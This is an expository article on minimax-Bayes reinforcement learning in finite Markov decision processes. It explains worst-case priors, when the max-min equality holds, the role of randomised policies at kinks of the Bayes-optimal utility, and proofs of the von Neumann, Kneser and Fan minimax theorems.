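# When the max-min equality holds between an agent and a worst-case prior, and why the proofs centre on finite MDPs

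## An agent, an unknown environment and a worst-case prior

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act in an unknown environment from the rewards its actions bring. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. Given a prior, the best way to behave is well defined, though often hard to compute. The choice of prior is harder to justify, because an agent with no knowledge of its domain has no obvious reason to prefer one distribution to another. A poor choice can lead the agent to do well in the environments it thought likely but badly in the one it is in.

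One response is to plan for the worst prior. The agent imagines an opponent, called Nature in the literature, who picks the prior to hurt it, and looks for the plan that does best against Nature. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) works out the basic theory of this approach for agents that act over many steps. The approach turns the choice of a prior into a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The order of moves can matter in such games, because if the agent commits first, Nature can fit the prior to the agent's plan. A minimax theorem gives conditions under which the agent does equally well whether it moves first or second.

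### Environments, histories and policies

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of moving to each possible next state. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. It runs for T steps, where T is called the horizon, and the agent wants to maximise its expected total reward over them. A finite MDP has finitely many states and actions, and Buening and colleagues also keep T fixed and finite in their theory. Their agent sees its current state and knows the rewards, but does not know the transition probabilities.

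Two small MDPs, μ1 and μ2, provide a numerical example. Each has a state s that gives a reward of 1 per step and an absorbing state, which no action leads out of, that gives a reward of 0. The agent starts in s, the horizon is T = 3, and there are two actions, A and B. In μ1, action A keeps the agent in s and action B moves it to the absorbing state. In μ2 the actions swap roles. An agent that knew which MDP it faced would collect 3 by repeating the safe action, but an agent that doesn't know has to guess on its first move.

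The agent can base each action only on its history, which consists of the states it has visited and the actions it has taken so far. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action after each possible history. A deterministic policy never randomises, and a memoryless policy depends only on the current state. A mixed policy is a probability distribution over deterministic policies, from which the agent draws one at the start and follows it to the end.

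Buening and colleagues recall two standard facts about when simple policies are good enough. In a single known MDP, some deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal. Against a fixed prior over several MDPs, some deterministic policy is still optimal, but it may need the whole history, because the history carries evidence about which MDP the agent is in. Both facts assume that the MDP or prior is fixed, so they do not imply that a deterministic policy is good enough against an opponent who picks the prior after seeing the policy.

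In the example, an agent that is still in s after one step knows its environment, because only μ1 allows that after A and only μ2 allows it after B. It can then do no better than repeat the action that worked. An agent that has fallen into the absorbing state has nothing left to decide. Abandoning a successful first action lowers the agent's reward in one environment and gains nothing in the other, so the only choice that matters is the probability q of playing A first.

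The agent always receives a reward of 1 at the first step because it starts in s. In μ1, starting with A gives a total of 3 and starting with B gives 1, so the expected total is 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. In μ2 the totals are swapped, so the expected total is q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q. Increasing q therefore raises the agent's utility in μ1 by the same amount that it lowers it in μ2.

### Priors and utility

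Let M be the set of MDPs that the agent might face. Androulakis (2014), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, a master's thesis that poses the problem in this form, points out that the make-up of M already reflects what the agent knows: a very unsure agent lists candidates that differ widely, and a better-informed one can keep to candidates that resemble each other. A prior β then attaches a probability to each candidate. Write U(π, μ) for the expected total reward of policy π in the environment μ. The utility of π against the prior is the average

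U(π, β) = Σ β(μ) U(π, μ),

with the sum running over the environments in M (an integral takes its place when M is infinite). The highest utility that any allowed policy reaches against β is the Bayes-optimal utility, U*(β), and a policy that reaches it is a best response to β.

With two environments a single number describes the prior, so let β stand for the probability of μ1. The utility in the example becomes

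U(q, β) = β(1 + 2q) + (1 − β)(3 − 2q) = 3 − 2β + 2q(2β − 1).

An agent with the prior β = 0.8 sets q = 1, because the factor 2β − 1 is positive, and expects 2.6. If the environment is μ2, the agent collects 1 because its prior was wrong, even though the rest of its calculation was correct.

The prior β can express the agent's own belief, in which case U(π, β) is what the agent subjectively expects. It can also describe a real lottery that selects the environment, in which case U(π, β) is what the agent will get on average, and an agent that knows the lottery's odds will expect that amount. The worst-case approach keeps the mathematics of the lottery but lets Nature choose the odds by picking any prior from a permitted set B.

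For a fixed policy π, U(π, β) is a weighted average of the policy's utilities in the separate environments, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. If Nature knows the policy before choosing β, it therefore doesn't need to randomise and can put all the probability on the environment where the policy does worst. As long as B contains these one-environment priors, a guarantee against every prior is the same as a guarantee in every environment. Nature gains from spreading the probability only when it has to choose without knowing the policy.

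### From statistics to reinforcement learning

The worst-case prior comes from statistics. In 1939 Abraham Wald proposed judging a statistical procedure by its maximum risk, which is its expected loss in the worst state of the world, and by 1945 he had recognised the link to John von Neumann's theory of games. (The MacTutor history of mathematics archive records some disagreement over how far the 1939 paper depended on von Neumann's work of 1928.) *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) gave the full account. One of its examples is an inspector who must accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods after testing a sample. The right decision depends on the proportion of defective units, which the inspector does not know and for which there may be no sensible prior.

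Wald called a prior least favourable if the lowest average risk achievable against it is at least as high as against any other prior. In terms of utility, it is a prior at which U* is smallest. He showed that under fairly weak conditions the procedure with the smallest maximum risk is also a Bayesian's best response to a least favourable prior. He wrote that the analogy with a game fails in one respect, since "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk. But because the experimenter does not know Nature's choice, he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if Nature were hostile. He added that even for readers who reject this approach, the game yields results about which procedures are worth considering.

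As early as 1949, Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick studied problems with several stages in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*. At each stage, the decision maker either stops and acts or takes another observation, which adds to the loss. Buening and colleagues regard that work as treating Bayes and minimax solutions without combining them, and they credit the combined "minimax-Bayes" idea to James Berger's 1985 textbook *Statistical Decision Theory and Bayesian Analysis*.

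The step to MDPs came much later. In *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*, Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014) set a Bayesian agent against a Nature who chooses the prior over MDPs, and adapted a method from online learning to find good policies. The agent keeps a weight on each candidate policy, Nature picks the worst prior for the agent given those weights, and the agent then raises the weights of the policies that did well against that prior. They considered this feasible for small problems but saw no useful procedure for large ones. Nine years later, Buening and colleagues contributed results on when the order of moves matters, along with further algorithms and experiments. They work mostly with regret, the shortfall against a better-informed agent, because if Nature minimised utility, it could pick environments where every reward is zero.

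### Who commits first

Suppose the agent moves first. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Minimax Procedures*, a set of lecture slides on statistical theory, spells out this case for a statistician: the statistician commits to a procedure, knowing that Nature will see it and reply with the prior that is worst for that procedure. The best the agent can then secure is the max-min value,

max_π min_β U(π, β).

If Nature moves first, the agent sees the prior and plays a best response, so Nature picks the prior that makes even the best response as poor as possible. The outcome is the min-max value,

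min_β max_π U(π, β) = min_β U*(β).

Seeing the opponent's move can never hurt, so the max-min value should not exceed the min-max value. The proof takes three lines.

1. For every policy π and every prior β, min_β′ U(π, β′) ≤ U(π, β) ≤ max_π′ U(π′, β).
2. The left end depends only on π and the right end only on β, so every possible left end is at most every possible right end.
3. In particular the largest left end, the max-min value, is at most the smallest right end, the min-max value.

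The argument holds for any U and any two sets, so the gap, defined as the min-max value minus the max-min value, is never negative. When the gap is zero, the game "has a value".

A zero gap gives the agent more than the agreement of two numbers. Let π* be a policy that attains the max-min value, let β* be a prior that attains the min-max value, and let v be their common size. Then

v = min_β U(π*, β) ≤ U(π*, β*) ≤ max_π U(π, β*) = v,

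and since the two ends are equal, everything between them is equal too. So π* secures at least v against every prior, and it is also a best response to β*. In turn, no prior is worse for π* than β*. Such a pair is a saddle point. The cautious agent can regard itself as an ordinary Bayesian who happens to hold the prior β*, and a search over priors for the lowest point of U* will reveal how much the agent can guarantee.

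When the gap is positive, this agreement no longer holds. An agent that knows Nature's prior can achieve at least the min-max value in expectation, whatever that prior is, but no policy guarantees this value for an agent that commits first.

When the set of policies or priors is infinite, a largest or smallest value may not exist, and limits (suprema and infima) must be used instead. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis infer from the equality of the two values that a best max-min policy exists, but this does not follow in general. For example, if μ1 is the only environment and every q below 1 is allowed but q = 1 is not, both values are 3 in the limit, but no allowed policy reaches 3.

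In the two-environment example, every maximum and minimum is attained. If the agent commits to q, Nature chooses the worse environment, and the agent gets the smaller of 1 + 2q and 3 − 2q. Both equal 2 at q = 1/2, and one of them is below 2 at any other q, so the max-min value is 2. If Nature commits to β, the agent opens with whichever action is more likely to be safe and gets U*(β), the larger of 1 + 2β and 3 − 2β. This is smallest at β = 1/2, where its graph has a kink and its value is also 2, so the gap between the max-min and min-max values is zero.

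The policy q = 1/2 is an equalising policy, meaning it has the same utility in both environments. As a mixed policy, it has the agent toss a fair coin once at the start to choose between "always A" and "always B". But it is not the only best response to the prior β = 1/2. Every q has utility 2 under that prior, including q = 1, which has utility only 1 in μ2. An agent that found the worst prior and then played an arbitrary best response to it could easily lose the guarantee of utility 2 in both environments.

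The equality also depends on whether the agent may randomise. If it may not, q must be 0 or 1, and the agent can guarantee at most 1. If nature moves first, it still cannot hold the agent below 2, because a best response to a known prior needs no randomness. With the same rewards, environments and priors as before, the gap is now 1.

Von Neumann's theory covered players with finitely many strategies, but statisticians usually have infinitely many. To get the max-min equality, an earlier paper of Wald's therefore assumed that the set of possible distributions is compact (roughly, that it has no missing limits and does not run off to infinity) and that losses vary continuously. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949), an article with the same title as his later book, weakened or dropped those assumptions, partly because ordinary statistical problems violate them. For an agent in an unknown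 MDP, the question is likewise which properties of the utility, the policies available to the agent and the priors available to Nature make the gap zero.

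## What convexity and differentiability in the prior contribute

Androulakis and Dimitrakakis state that the gap is zero if the Bayes-optimal utility U*, as a function of the prior, is convex and differentiable everywhere. Buening and colleagues repeat the condition nine years later in nearly the same words. Instead of proving it, both papers refer the reader to Grünwald and Dawid (2004), *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, a long article on statistical decisions that does not deal with MDPs.

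Convexity in the prior holds in every problem of this kind, whether or not the game has a value, so differentiability is the only real restriction. Finite MDPs usually violate it at the worst-case prior, which is the only prior where it matters.

### The theorem behind the condition

Grünwald and Dawid consider a decision maker who picks an act a, after which Nature reveals an outcome x and the decision maker suffers a loss L(x, a). The decision maker knows only that the distribution P of the outcome belongs to some set Γ. They define the generalised entropy of P as the smallest expected loss that any act achieves against it:

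H(P) = inf_a L(P, a).

The name comes from the special case where the act is to announce a probability for every outcome, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability announced for the outcome that occurs. H(P) is then Shannon's entropy, the usual measure of how uncertain a distribution is. Other losses give other entropies. For example, if the act is to guess a number and the loss is the squared error, H(P) is the variance.

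This applies to an agent in an unknown MDP if the outcome is the environment, the act is a policy and the loss is the negative of the utility. Then P becomes the prior β, Γ becomes Nature's set B, and H(β) = −U*(β). A prior of maximum generalised entropy is therefore the same as a least favourable prior.

In these terms, the theorem on differentiability has three hypotheses.

1. B is convex, which means that it contains every mixture of any two of its priors.
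2. Some prior β* in B minimises U* over B, the minimum is finite, and some policy π* is a best response to β*.
3. For every prior β in B there is a probability distribution β₀, inside or outside B, such that β* lies strictly between β₀ and β on a straight line, and U* is differentiable at β* along that line.

The conclusion is that π* and β* form a saddle point. Unlike the short condition, this result requires differentiability only at β* and assumes that a worst prior and a best response to it exist.

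Grünwald and Dawid present differentiability of U* only as a sufficient condition for a game to have a value. They describe it as "strong but often easy to check" and follow it with another condition that is typically weaker but can be harder to verify. For problems with finitely many outcomes and a bounded loss, they give a separate theorem, a variant of von Neumann's, that uses no derivatives. They offer the differentiability theorem for losses that may be unbounded, such as the logarithmic loss. In a finite set of finite MDPs with bounded rewards and a fixed horizon, the loss is bounded.

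### Convexity holds in every case

To prove that U* is convex, take two priors β₀ and β₁ and a number λ between 0 and 1, and let β_λ = (1 − λ)β₀ + λβ₁ be their mixture. The utility of a fixed policy is linear in the prior, so for every policy π

U(π, β_λ) = (1 − λ)U(π, β₀) + λU(π, β₁) ≤ (1 − λ)U*(β₀) + λU*(β₁).

The right-hand side does not depend on π, so it also bounds the maximum of the left-hand side over π, which is U*(β_λ). This bound is the definition of convexity. Drawing an environment from β_λ is equivalent to tossing a biased coin to choose β₀ or β₁, then drawing from the chosen prior. The right-hand side is the most an agent could expect if it saw the result of the toss, and an agent that doesn't see it can do no better.

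(Buening and colleagues present convexity together with the bound that U*(β) is at most the average of the utilities an agent could reach if it knew the environment. That bound compares U* only with its values at the one-environment priors, so it follows from convexity but does not imply it.)

The proof uses no property of the set of policies, so U* is convex even if the agent can use only deterministic policies, only memoryless ones, or only ten hand-written ones. Convexity therefore cannot explain why some games have a value and others don't. In the two-environment example, U*(β) = 1 + 2·max(β, 1 − β) whether or not the agent may randomise, but the gap is 0 with randomisation and 1 without it.

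None of this helps unless B is convex, because otherwise Nature may be unable to choose the mixture β_λ. If B held only the two one-environment priors, the min-max value in the example would rise from 2 to 3, while the max-min value would stay at 2.

### How a slope turns into a guarantee

With two environments, the graph of each policy's utility is a straight line from its utility in μ2 at β = 0 to its utility in μ1 at β = 1. If Nature may choose any prior, the policy guarantees the utility at the lower end of its line. The graph of U* is the upper edge of all these lines. *Priors and uncertainty in reinforcement learning* (Jorge, 2023), a thesis by one of Buening's co-authors, explains that with more environments the lines become planes or hyperplanes.

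The line of a best response to some prior touches the graph of U* at that prior and lies on or below it elsewhere. Suppose U* is lowest at a prior β* strictly between 0 and 1. A policy that guarantees the min-max value U*(β*) must have a line that passes through this lowest point and never drops below its height. Only a horizontal line does that, so the gap is zero, with the max-min value attained, exactly when some available policy has a horizontal line through that point.

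If U* is differentiable at β*, every best response to β* has such a line. Let π* be one of them.

1. The difference D(β) = U*(β) − U(π*, β) is never negative, and it is zero at β*. So D has a minimum at β*.
2. Both terms of D are differentiable at β*, so the slope of D there is zero. The line of π* therefore has the same slope as U* at β*.
3. U* itself has a minimum at β*, so that common slope is zero.
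4. The utility of π* is therefore U*(β*) against every prior. The policy guarantees the min-max value, and since the gap is never negative, it must be zero.

The argument never mixes two policies, so if the agent can choose only among deterministic policies, a deterministic policy completes the saddle point. The argument uses the linearity of U(π*, β) in β, not the convexity of U*. With more than two environments, the same argument applies along every straight line through β*.

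The second step is a case of Danskin's theorem, which John Danskin published in a 1967 book on max-min problems. It applies to a function f(β) = max_z φ(β, z), where z ranges over a compact set and φ is suitably smooth. At any β, the slope of f in a given direction is the largest slope of φ(·, z) in that direction among the z that attain the maximum. If only one z attains it, f is differentiable at β with the same slope as φ(·, z), but if several attain it with different slopes, f has a kink there.

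For U*, the z are policies and the maximising ones are best responses. Under the theorem, U* can be differentiable even where the best response is not unique, because two policies may behave differently and still have the same line. It then makes no difference which one the agent plays. Grünwald and Dawid call a loss "relatively strict" if the best responses to each distribution in Γ always agree in this way, with equal expected losses against every distribution in Γ.

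### A smooth example

In a one-step problem, an unknown θ is either 0 or 1 and the agent chooses a number a between 0 and 1. Its utility is −(θ − a)², so it wants a to be close to θ. The two values of θ play the part of the two environments. If β is the probability that θ = 1, then

U(a, β) = −β(1 − a)² − (1 − β)a² = −(a − β)² − β(1 − β).

The best response to β is a = β, which gives U*(β) = −β(1 − β). This curve has no kinks, and its slope at β is 2β − 1. For a fixed choice a, the payoff is linear in β with slope a² − (1 − a)² = 2a − 1. The two slopes are equal when a = β, as Danskin's theorem requires.

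U* is lowest at β = 1/2, where it equals −1/4. The best response there is a = 1/2, which has utility −1/4 for both values of θ, so it is an equalising policy and guarantees the min-max value. The agent gains nothing by randomising, because the utility is strictly concave in a, so a lottery over several values of a does worse than choosing their mean.

This utility is, up to a factor of two, minus the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. Grünwald and Dawid solve that problem by finding the maximum-entropy distribution and taking the only best response to it. One would hope to follow the same procedure in general.

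Even if U* is smooth everywhere, a saddle point may not exist. If the agent in the example may choose any a except 1/2, then U*, defined as a supremum, is the same smooth curve as before. The agent can guarantee amounts as close to −1/4 as it likes, but no policy guarantees −1/4 itself, because the worst prior no longer has a best response.

Smoothness everywhere isn't necessary either. Suppose a = 1/2 is available again and the agent has one further option, with utility −0.96 if θ = 0 and 0.04 if θ = 1. The option's expected utility is the line −0.96 + β, which crosses the old curve at β = 0.8 and lies above it from there on. The new U* has a kink at 0.8, so the short condition fails. But U* is still lowest at β = 1/2, and a = 1/2 still forms a saddle point with that prior.

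### Worst priors at the edge

If β* is on the boundary of B, the slope of U* there need not be zero. In the two-environment example, let B contain only the priors that give μ1 a probability of at least 0.7. On this set U*(β) = 1 + 2β, which has its minimum of 2.4 at β = 0.7. The slope there is 2, but Nature can move only towards larger β, where utility rises. The best response is to start with A. Its utility is also 1 + 2β, so it secures at least 2.4 against every prior in B without randomising.

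The third hypothesis of the theorem covers this case because β₀ may lie outside B. The prior β = 0.6, for example, is a valid distribution even though Nature cannot choose it, and U* is differentiable along the line from 0.6 through 0.7 into B. Only the third step of the four-step proof changes. In that step, the slope of U* from β* towards any other prior in B is at least zero, which is enough for the guarantee.

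The policy "start with A" has utility 3 in μ1 and 1 in μ2, so it is not an equalising policy. It does not need to guarantee 2.4 in each environment separately, because Nature cannot choose μ2 with certainty. Grünwald and Dawid note that the saddle-point policy must equalise when β* is an interior point of Γ, meaning that every line through β* continues inside Γ on both sides.

A different difficulty arises if β* gives some environment probability zero. A line from a prior that gives this environment positive probability cannot continue past β*, because the environment's probability would become negative. The theorem then does not apply, and its conclusion can fail. Suppose the agent has two policies. The first has utility 0 in μ1 and 1 in μ2, and the second has utility 2 in μ1 and 1 in μ2. If β is the probability of μ1, then U*(β) = 1 + β, a straight line with its minimum at β = 0. Both policies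 are best responses to that prior, but the first guarantees only 0, while the second guarantees the min-max value of 1.

The game in this last example still has a value. By Danskin's theorem, the slope of U* into the interval at the edge is the largest slope among the best responses. This slope cannot be negative at a minimum, so the expected utility of a best response with that slope never falls below U*(β*). With two environments and a compact set of policies, a saddle point therefore exists whenever a worst prior is at either end of the interval, though some of the agent's best responses may not give one.

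Androulakis and Dimitrakakis also claim that if the game has a value, some equalising policy is optimal for the worst prior. This fails in some edge cases, even if Nature may choose any prior. One such case adds to the example a third environment, μ3, in which both actions keep the agent in state s. Every policy has utility 3 in μ3, but no policy has utility 3 in both μ1 and μ2, so no equalising policy exists. The game still has the value 2, because the fair coin toss guarantees 2 and Nature can prevent the agent from getting more than 2 by giving μ1 and μ2 probability 1/2 each.

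A weaker statement is true if B contains the one-environment priors. At a saddle point, the policy's utility is at least the value v in every environment and averages exactly v under β*. It must therefore equal v in every environment to which β* gives positive probability, but it may be higher in the others, as it is in μ3. Grünwald and Dawid prove a corresponding result for general losses. They add that with a continuous range of outcomes, the worst distribution will typically be concentrated on isolated points, and the robust act then does not equalise.

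### The kink in the two-environment example

When Nature can choose any prior over the original two environments, U* has slope −2 to the left of β = 1/2 and slope 2 to the right. It is differentiable at every prior strictly between 0 and 1 except 1/2, where it reaches its minimum, so neither the short condition nor the exact theorem applies.

The deterministic best responses to β = 1/2 are "always A" and "always B", ignoring differences that don't affect utility. Their utilities are (3, 1) and (1, 3), listing μ1 first, so each guarantees only 1, and their lines have slopes 2 and −2. Their even mixture has utilities (2, 2), so its line is horizontal and it guarantees 2.

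At a kink, lines of many slopes can touch the graph of U* from below, here those with slopes from −2 to 2. The deterministic policies give only the two extreme slopes, but mixing them gives every slope in between, including zero. Randomisation therefore plays the role that differentiability played in the smooth example.

The weights follow from the slopes. Suppose two best responses to β* have slopes s₁ < 0 and s₂ > 0, and the agent plays the second with probability w. The mixture is flat when ws₂ + (1 − w)s₁ = 0, that is, when

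w = −s₁ / (s₂ − s₁).

If "always A" had the utilities (5, 1) and "always B" had (2, 3), the slopes would be 4 and −1. The lines would cross at β = 0.4, at a height of 2.6, and the agent would play "always A" with probability 1/5, which gives utility 2.6 in both environments. An agent that instead played "always A" with probability 0.4, to match the worst-case prior, would not guarantee 2.6.

Grünwald and Dawid discuss essentially the same kink for the zero-one loss, where the decision maker guesses the outcome and loses 1 if the guess is wrong. (Utility in the two-environment example is 3 minus twice this loss, with the first action as the guess.) With two outcomes, every lottery over guesses is a best response to the even distribution, but only the even lottery is robust. They write that knowing the maximum-entropy distribution is then "of no help whatsoever" in finding the robust act, but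 that it can help if Γ is smaller. The set of priors with β at least 0.7 is an example, because it excludes the kink and its worst prior has a single best response.

### Why finite problems usually have kinks

A finite MDP with a fixed horizon has finitely many histories and so finitely many deterministic policies. The two-environment example has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories that end in a decision, and so 2²¹ deterministic policies, or about two million. For any given prior, one of these policies is optimal, so U* is the maximum of finitely many linear functions. Its graph is piecewise linear, as Androulakis and Dimitrakakis point out, and in this example it consists of just two line segments.

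A piecewise-linear convex function typically has its lowest point at a corner. The same holds, upside down, for Bayesian regret. The lowest Bayesian regret that the agent can reach against β is

min_π L(π, β) = Σ β(μ) U*(μ) − U*(β).

The sum on the right is linear in β, so the regret curve has kinks at the same priors as U*. The curve is concave, and Nature chooses the prior where it is highest. Buening and colleagues plotted this curve for two randomly generated MDPs with a horizon of five steps. It was piecewise linear, and two policies were best responses at the peak. A mixture of the two had the same regret under every prior. Buening and colleagues warn that a Bayes-optimal policy for the worst prior need not be a minimax policy, even though its regret at that prior equals the value of the game.

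U* is thus usually not differentiable for finite MDPs, yet Buening and colleagues prove that the game has a value in this case. Their proof relies on mixed policies and von Neumann's theorem and doesn't use derivatives. Jorge likewise derives the existence of a value from Maurice Sion's later minimax theorem, which has no condition on the slope of U*. Differentiability is sufficient for a zero gap when the other hypotheses hold, but it isn't necessary if the agent can randomise over finitely many policies.

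The distinction affects algorithms as well as proofs. Eysenbach, Tyo and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unknown Reward Functions*, studied an agent that knows how its actions change the state but not which reward function applies. They compute a least favourable prior over reward functions and take the Bayes-optimal policy for this prior to be the minimax policy. They support this step with a theorem from Berger's textbook, but the theorem also requires the policy's average loss under the prior to equal its largest loss in any environment. In the two-environment example, "always A" fails this requirement at β = 1/2, because its average utility is 2 and its lowest is 1.

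Eysenbach and colleagues find the prior by fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly responds to the average of the opponent's past choices. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in finite zero-sum games these averages approach optimal play for both sides. Her result applies to the agent's average policy, but their algorithm instead trains a new best response to the average prior and returns that.

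A best response to the worst-case prior can still be a minimax policy. The paper's example is a slot machine with 21 arms, numbered 0 to 20, and an unknown goal that is either 0 or one of the numbers from 11 to 20. Pulling arm s when the goal is g brings a reward of −(g − s)². The paper gives arm 11 as the minimax choice, but by this formula arm 10 is better, since its worst reward is −100 and that of arm 11 is −121. Under the prior that gives goals 0 and 20 probability 1/2 each, arm 10 is the only best response, with an expected reward of −100. So arm 10 and this prior form a saddle point, which makes this prior a worst case and arm 10 a minimax policy.

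In this finite problem, U* has no kink between those two goals at the even prior. If p is the probability of goal 20 and 1 − p that of goal 0, arm 10 is the best response for every p between 0.475 and 0.525. Its expected reward is −100 throughout, so the graph has a flat bottom with the even prior in the middle. Buening and colleagues write that with finitely many policies the worst prior is at a corner with at least two best responses, which is usually but, as this example shows, not always true.

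Removing one arm changes the result. With arms 0 to 19 and possible goals 0 and 19, the even prior has two best responses, arms 9 and 10. Each has a worst-case reward of −100, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected reward of −90.5 for either goal. An agent that computed the worst-case prior correctly and then played just one best response would therefore guarantee 9.5 less than it could have.

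These slot machines are coarse versions of the quadratic example. Suppose the agent must choose a from the grid 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1 without randomising. If n is even, the grid includes 1/2 and the gap is zero. If n is odd, the two choices nearest to 1/2 tie at the worst prior. The min-max value is then −(n² + 1)/(4n²), but the agent can guarantee only −(n + 1)²/(4n²), so the gap is 1/(2n). This is 1/2 when the agent can choose only 0 or 1, and 1/18 on a grid with ten points. If the agent may randomise, the gap is zero for every n. As the grid becomes finer, the straight pieces of U* approach the smooth curve −β(1 − β), and the gap without randomising shrinks to zero.

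## The general minimax theorems and what fails without each condition

In the two-environment example, randomising closes the gap even though U* has a kink at the worst prior. General minimax theorems explain why, and when the same holds in other problems. Their conditions restrict the two players' choice sets and how the payoff varies over them, but do not require the payoff or U* to be differentiable.

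The theorems apply to any zero-sum game. Let the agent choose x from a set X to maximise a payoff f(x, y), and let Nature choose y from a set Y to minimise it. For an agent in an unknown MDP, x is a policy, y is a prior and f is the utility U. A zero gap then means that

sup_x inf_y f(x, y) = inf_y sup_x f(x, y).

### Von Neumann's theorem and a proof by separation

Von Neumann's 1928 theorem covers games in which each player has finitely many pure strategies, meaning choices without randomness. The payoffs can be anything. Each player may use any lottery over their pure strategies, and f is the expected payoff when the two lotteries are independent. Under these conditions, the max-min and min-max values are equal, and each player has a lottery that attains this value.

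One proof is geometric. With n environments, it represents each policy as a point whose n coordinates are the policy's utilities in those environments. In the two-environment example, "always A" is the point (3, 1) and "always B" is (1, 3). Let C be the set of points the agent can reach when it may randomise. A lottery over two policies gives a point on the segment between their points, so C is convex.

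1. Let v be the max-min value. No point of C has all its coordinates above v, because the agent could then guarantee more than v.
2. Let D be the set of points whose coordinates all exceed v. C and D are convex and have no point in common. By the separating hyperplane theorem, there are weights w₁, …, wₙ, not all zero, such that Σ wᵢcᵢ ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ for every point c in C and every point d in D.
3. No weight is negative. If wᵢ were negative, increasing dᵢ without limit would push the right-hand side below the left. Dividing the weights by their sum therefore gives a probability distribution over the environments, which is a prior β.
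4. D contains points arbitrarily close to (v, …, v), whose weighted average is v. So Σ βᵢcᵢ ≤ v for every c in C. This means that no policy has a utility above v against β, or U*(β) ≤ v.
5. The min-max value is at most U*(β), so it is at most v. Since the gap is never negative, the two values are equal.

In the example, v is 2 and D is the region above and to the right of (2, 2). The line where the coordinates sum to 4 separates D from C. This line weights the two coordinates equally, so the worst-case prior gives each environment probability 1/2.

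If the agent cannot randomise, C shrinks to separate points, including (3, 1) and (1, 3), and v falls to 1. Separating weights would have to satisfy 3w₁ + w₂ ≤ w₁ + w₂ and w₁ + 3w₂ ≤ w₁ + w₂. Since the weights cannot be negative, both must be zero, so no separating line exists. The second step is the only one that needs C to be convex.

The proof never uses the assumption that the agent has finitely many policies. With infinitely many, v may be a supremum that no policy reaches, but Nature's prior still exists and the gap is still zero. *Equivalent Results in Minimax Theory* (Frenk, Kassay and Kolumbán, 2002) attributes this version, with one finite side and one arbitrary side, to a 1945 paper by Wald. The number of environments must be finite, because the separation takes place in a space with one dimension per environment.

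Von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, gives another standard proof. A linear program maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear constraints, and each program has a dual. If both have feasible solutions, their optimal values are equal. The agent chooses a lottery to maximise u, subject to the lottery having utility at least u in every environment. Nature chooses a prior to minimise v, subject to each of the agent's pure strategies having utility at most v against that prior. These two programs are duals, so the largest u equals the smallest v.

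In the two-environment example, the agent's constraints are u ≤ 1 + 2q and u ≤ 3 − 2q. Averaging them with equal weights gives u ≤ 2 for every q, so no policy can guarantee more than 2. These weights are the least favourable prior. Solving the two programs gives the agent's policy and Nature's prior, and both are optimal because the programs have equal values.

The choice between these proofs is largely a matter of taste. Frenk and colleagues show that the theorems of von Neumann, Wald, Kneser, Fan and several others all follow from one another, as does the theorem on separating a closed convex set from a compact convex one in finite dimensions. To derive each theorem from another, they need only elementary facts about compact sets and continuous functions.

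### Kneser and Fan: one compact side is enough

When Nature has infinitely many choices, the separation argument needs some help. Hellmuth Kneser found in 1952 that compactness on one side provides it.

The proof relies on the fact that if infinitely many closed subsets of a compact set have no point in common, then some finite number of them also have no point in common.

The payoff must also be upper semicontinuous in x and lower semicontinuous in y. Upper semicontinuity in x means that, for every y and every number c, the set of x with f(x, y) ≥ c is closed. As x approaches a limit, the payoff at the limit may then be higher than the nearby payoffs, but not lower. Lower semicontinuity in y means that, for every x and c, the set of y with f(x, y) ≤ c is closed, so the payoff at a limit may be lower but not higher. A continuous payoff has both properties.

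Kneser's theorem assumes that X is convex and compact, that Y is convex, and that f is upper semicontinuous in x and affine in each variable. (An affine function is a linear one plus a constant, so the payoff of a mixture is the average of the payoffs.) The conclusion is that

max_x inf_y f(x, y) = inf_y max_x f(x, y).

The theorem puts no compactness condition on Y and no continuity condition on how f varies with y.

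Fan, in *Minimax Theorems*, which appeared as a report in December 1952 and in print in 1953, weakened the conditions further. X and Y no longer need to be sets in which one can take averages. Instead, for any choices x₁ and x₂ of the agent and any t between 0 and 1, there must be a single choice x₀ with

f(x₀, y) ≥ t·f(x₁, y) + (1 − t)·f(x₂, y) for every y.

In other words, for any lottery over two choices, there is a single choice that does at least as well, whatever Nature does. Later authors call such a payoff concavelike in x. Nature's side must satisfy the reverse condition, which makes f convexlike in y. The earlier quadratic problem, where the agent picks a number a to match an unknown θ, meets the agent's condition because choosing the mean of a lottery does at least as well as playing the lottery.

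The theorem follows from the separation argument once compactness has cut Nature's choices down to a finite number.

1. Take any number α above the max-min value. For every x, some y gives f(x, y) < α.
2. The sets {x : f(x, y) ≥ α}, one for each y, therefore have no point in common. They are closed because f is upper semicontinuous in x. Since X is compact, finitely many choices y₁, …, yₘ already leave no common point.
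3. Even against an opponent limited to y₁, …, yₘ, then, the agent cannot secure α. A lottery would not help, because some single x does at least as well. With only m opposing choices, the separation argument gives weights w₁, …, wₘ that add up to 1, with Σ wₖ f(x, yₖ) < α for every x.
4. By the condition on Nature's side, a single y₀ satisfies f(x, y₀) ≤ Σ wₖ f(x, yₖ) < α for every x. The min-max value is therefore at most α.

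Since α can be arbitrarily close to the max-min value, the gap is zero. The proof uses compactness and semicontinuity only in the second step, and it uses the conditions on mixtures in the third and fourth. Fan's own proof handles the finite stage differently, starting with two of the opponent's choices and adding the others one at a time by induction.

Replacing f by −f swaps the players' roles, so the equality also holds if Nature's set is the compact one and f is lower semicontinuous in y. Fan states the theorem with the minimising player's set compact.

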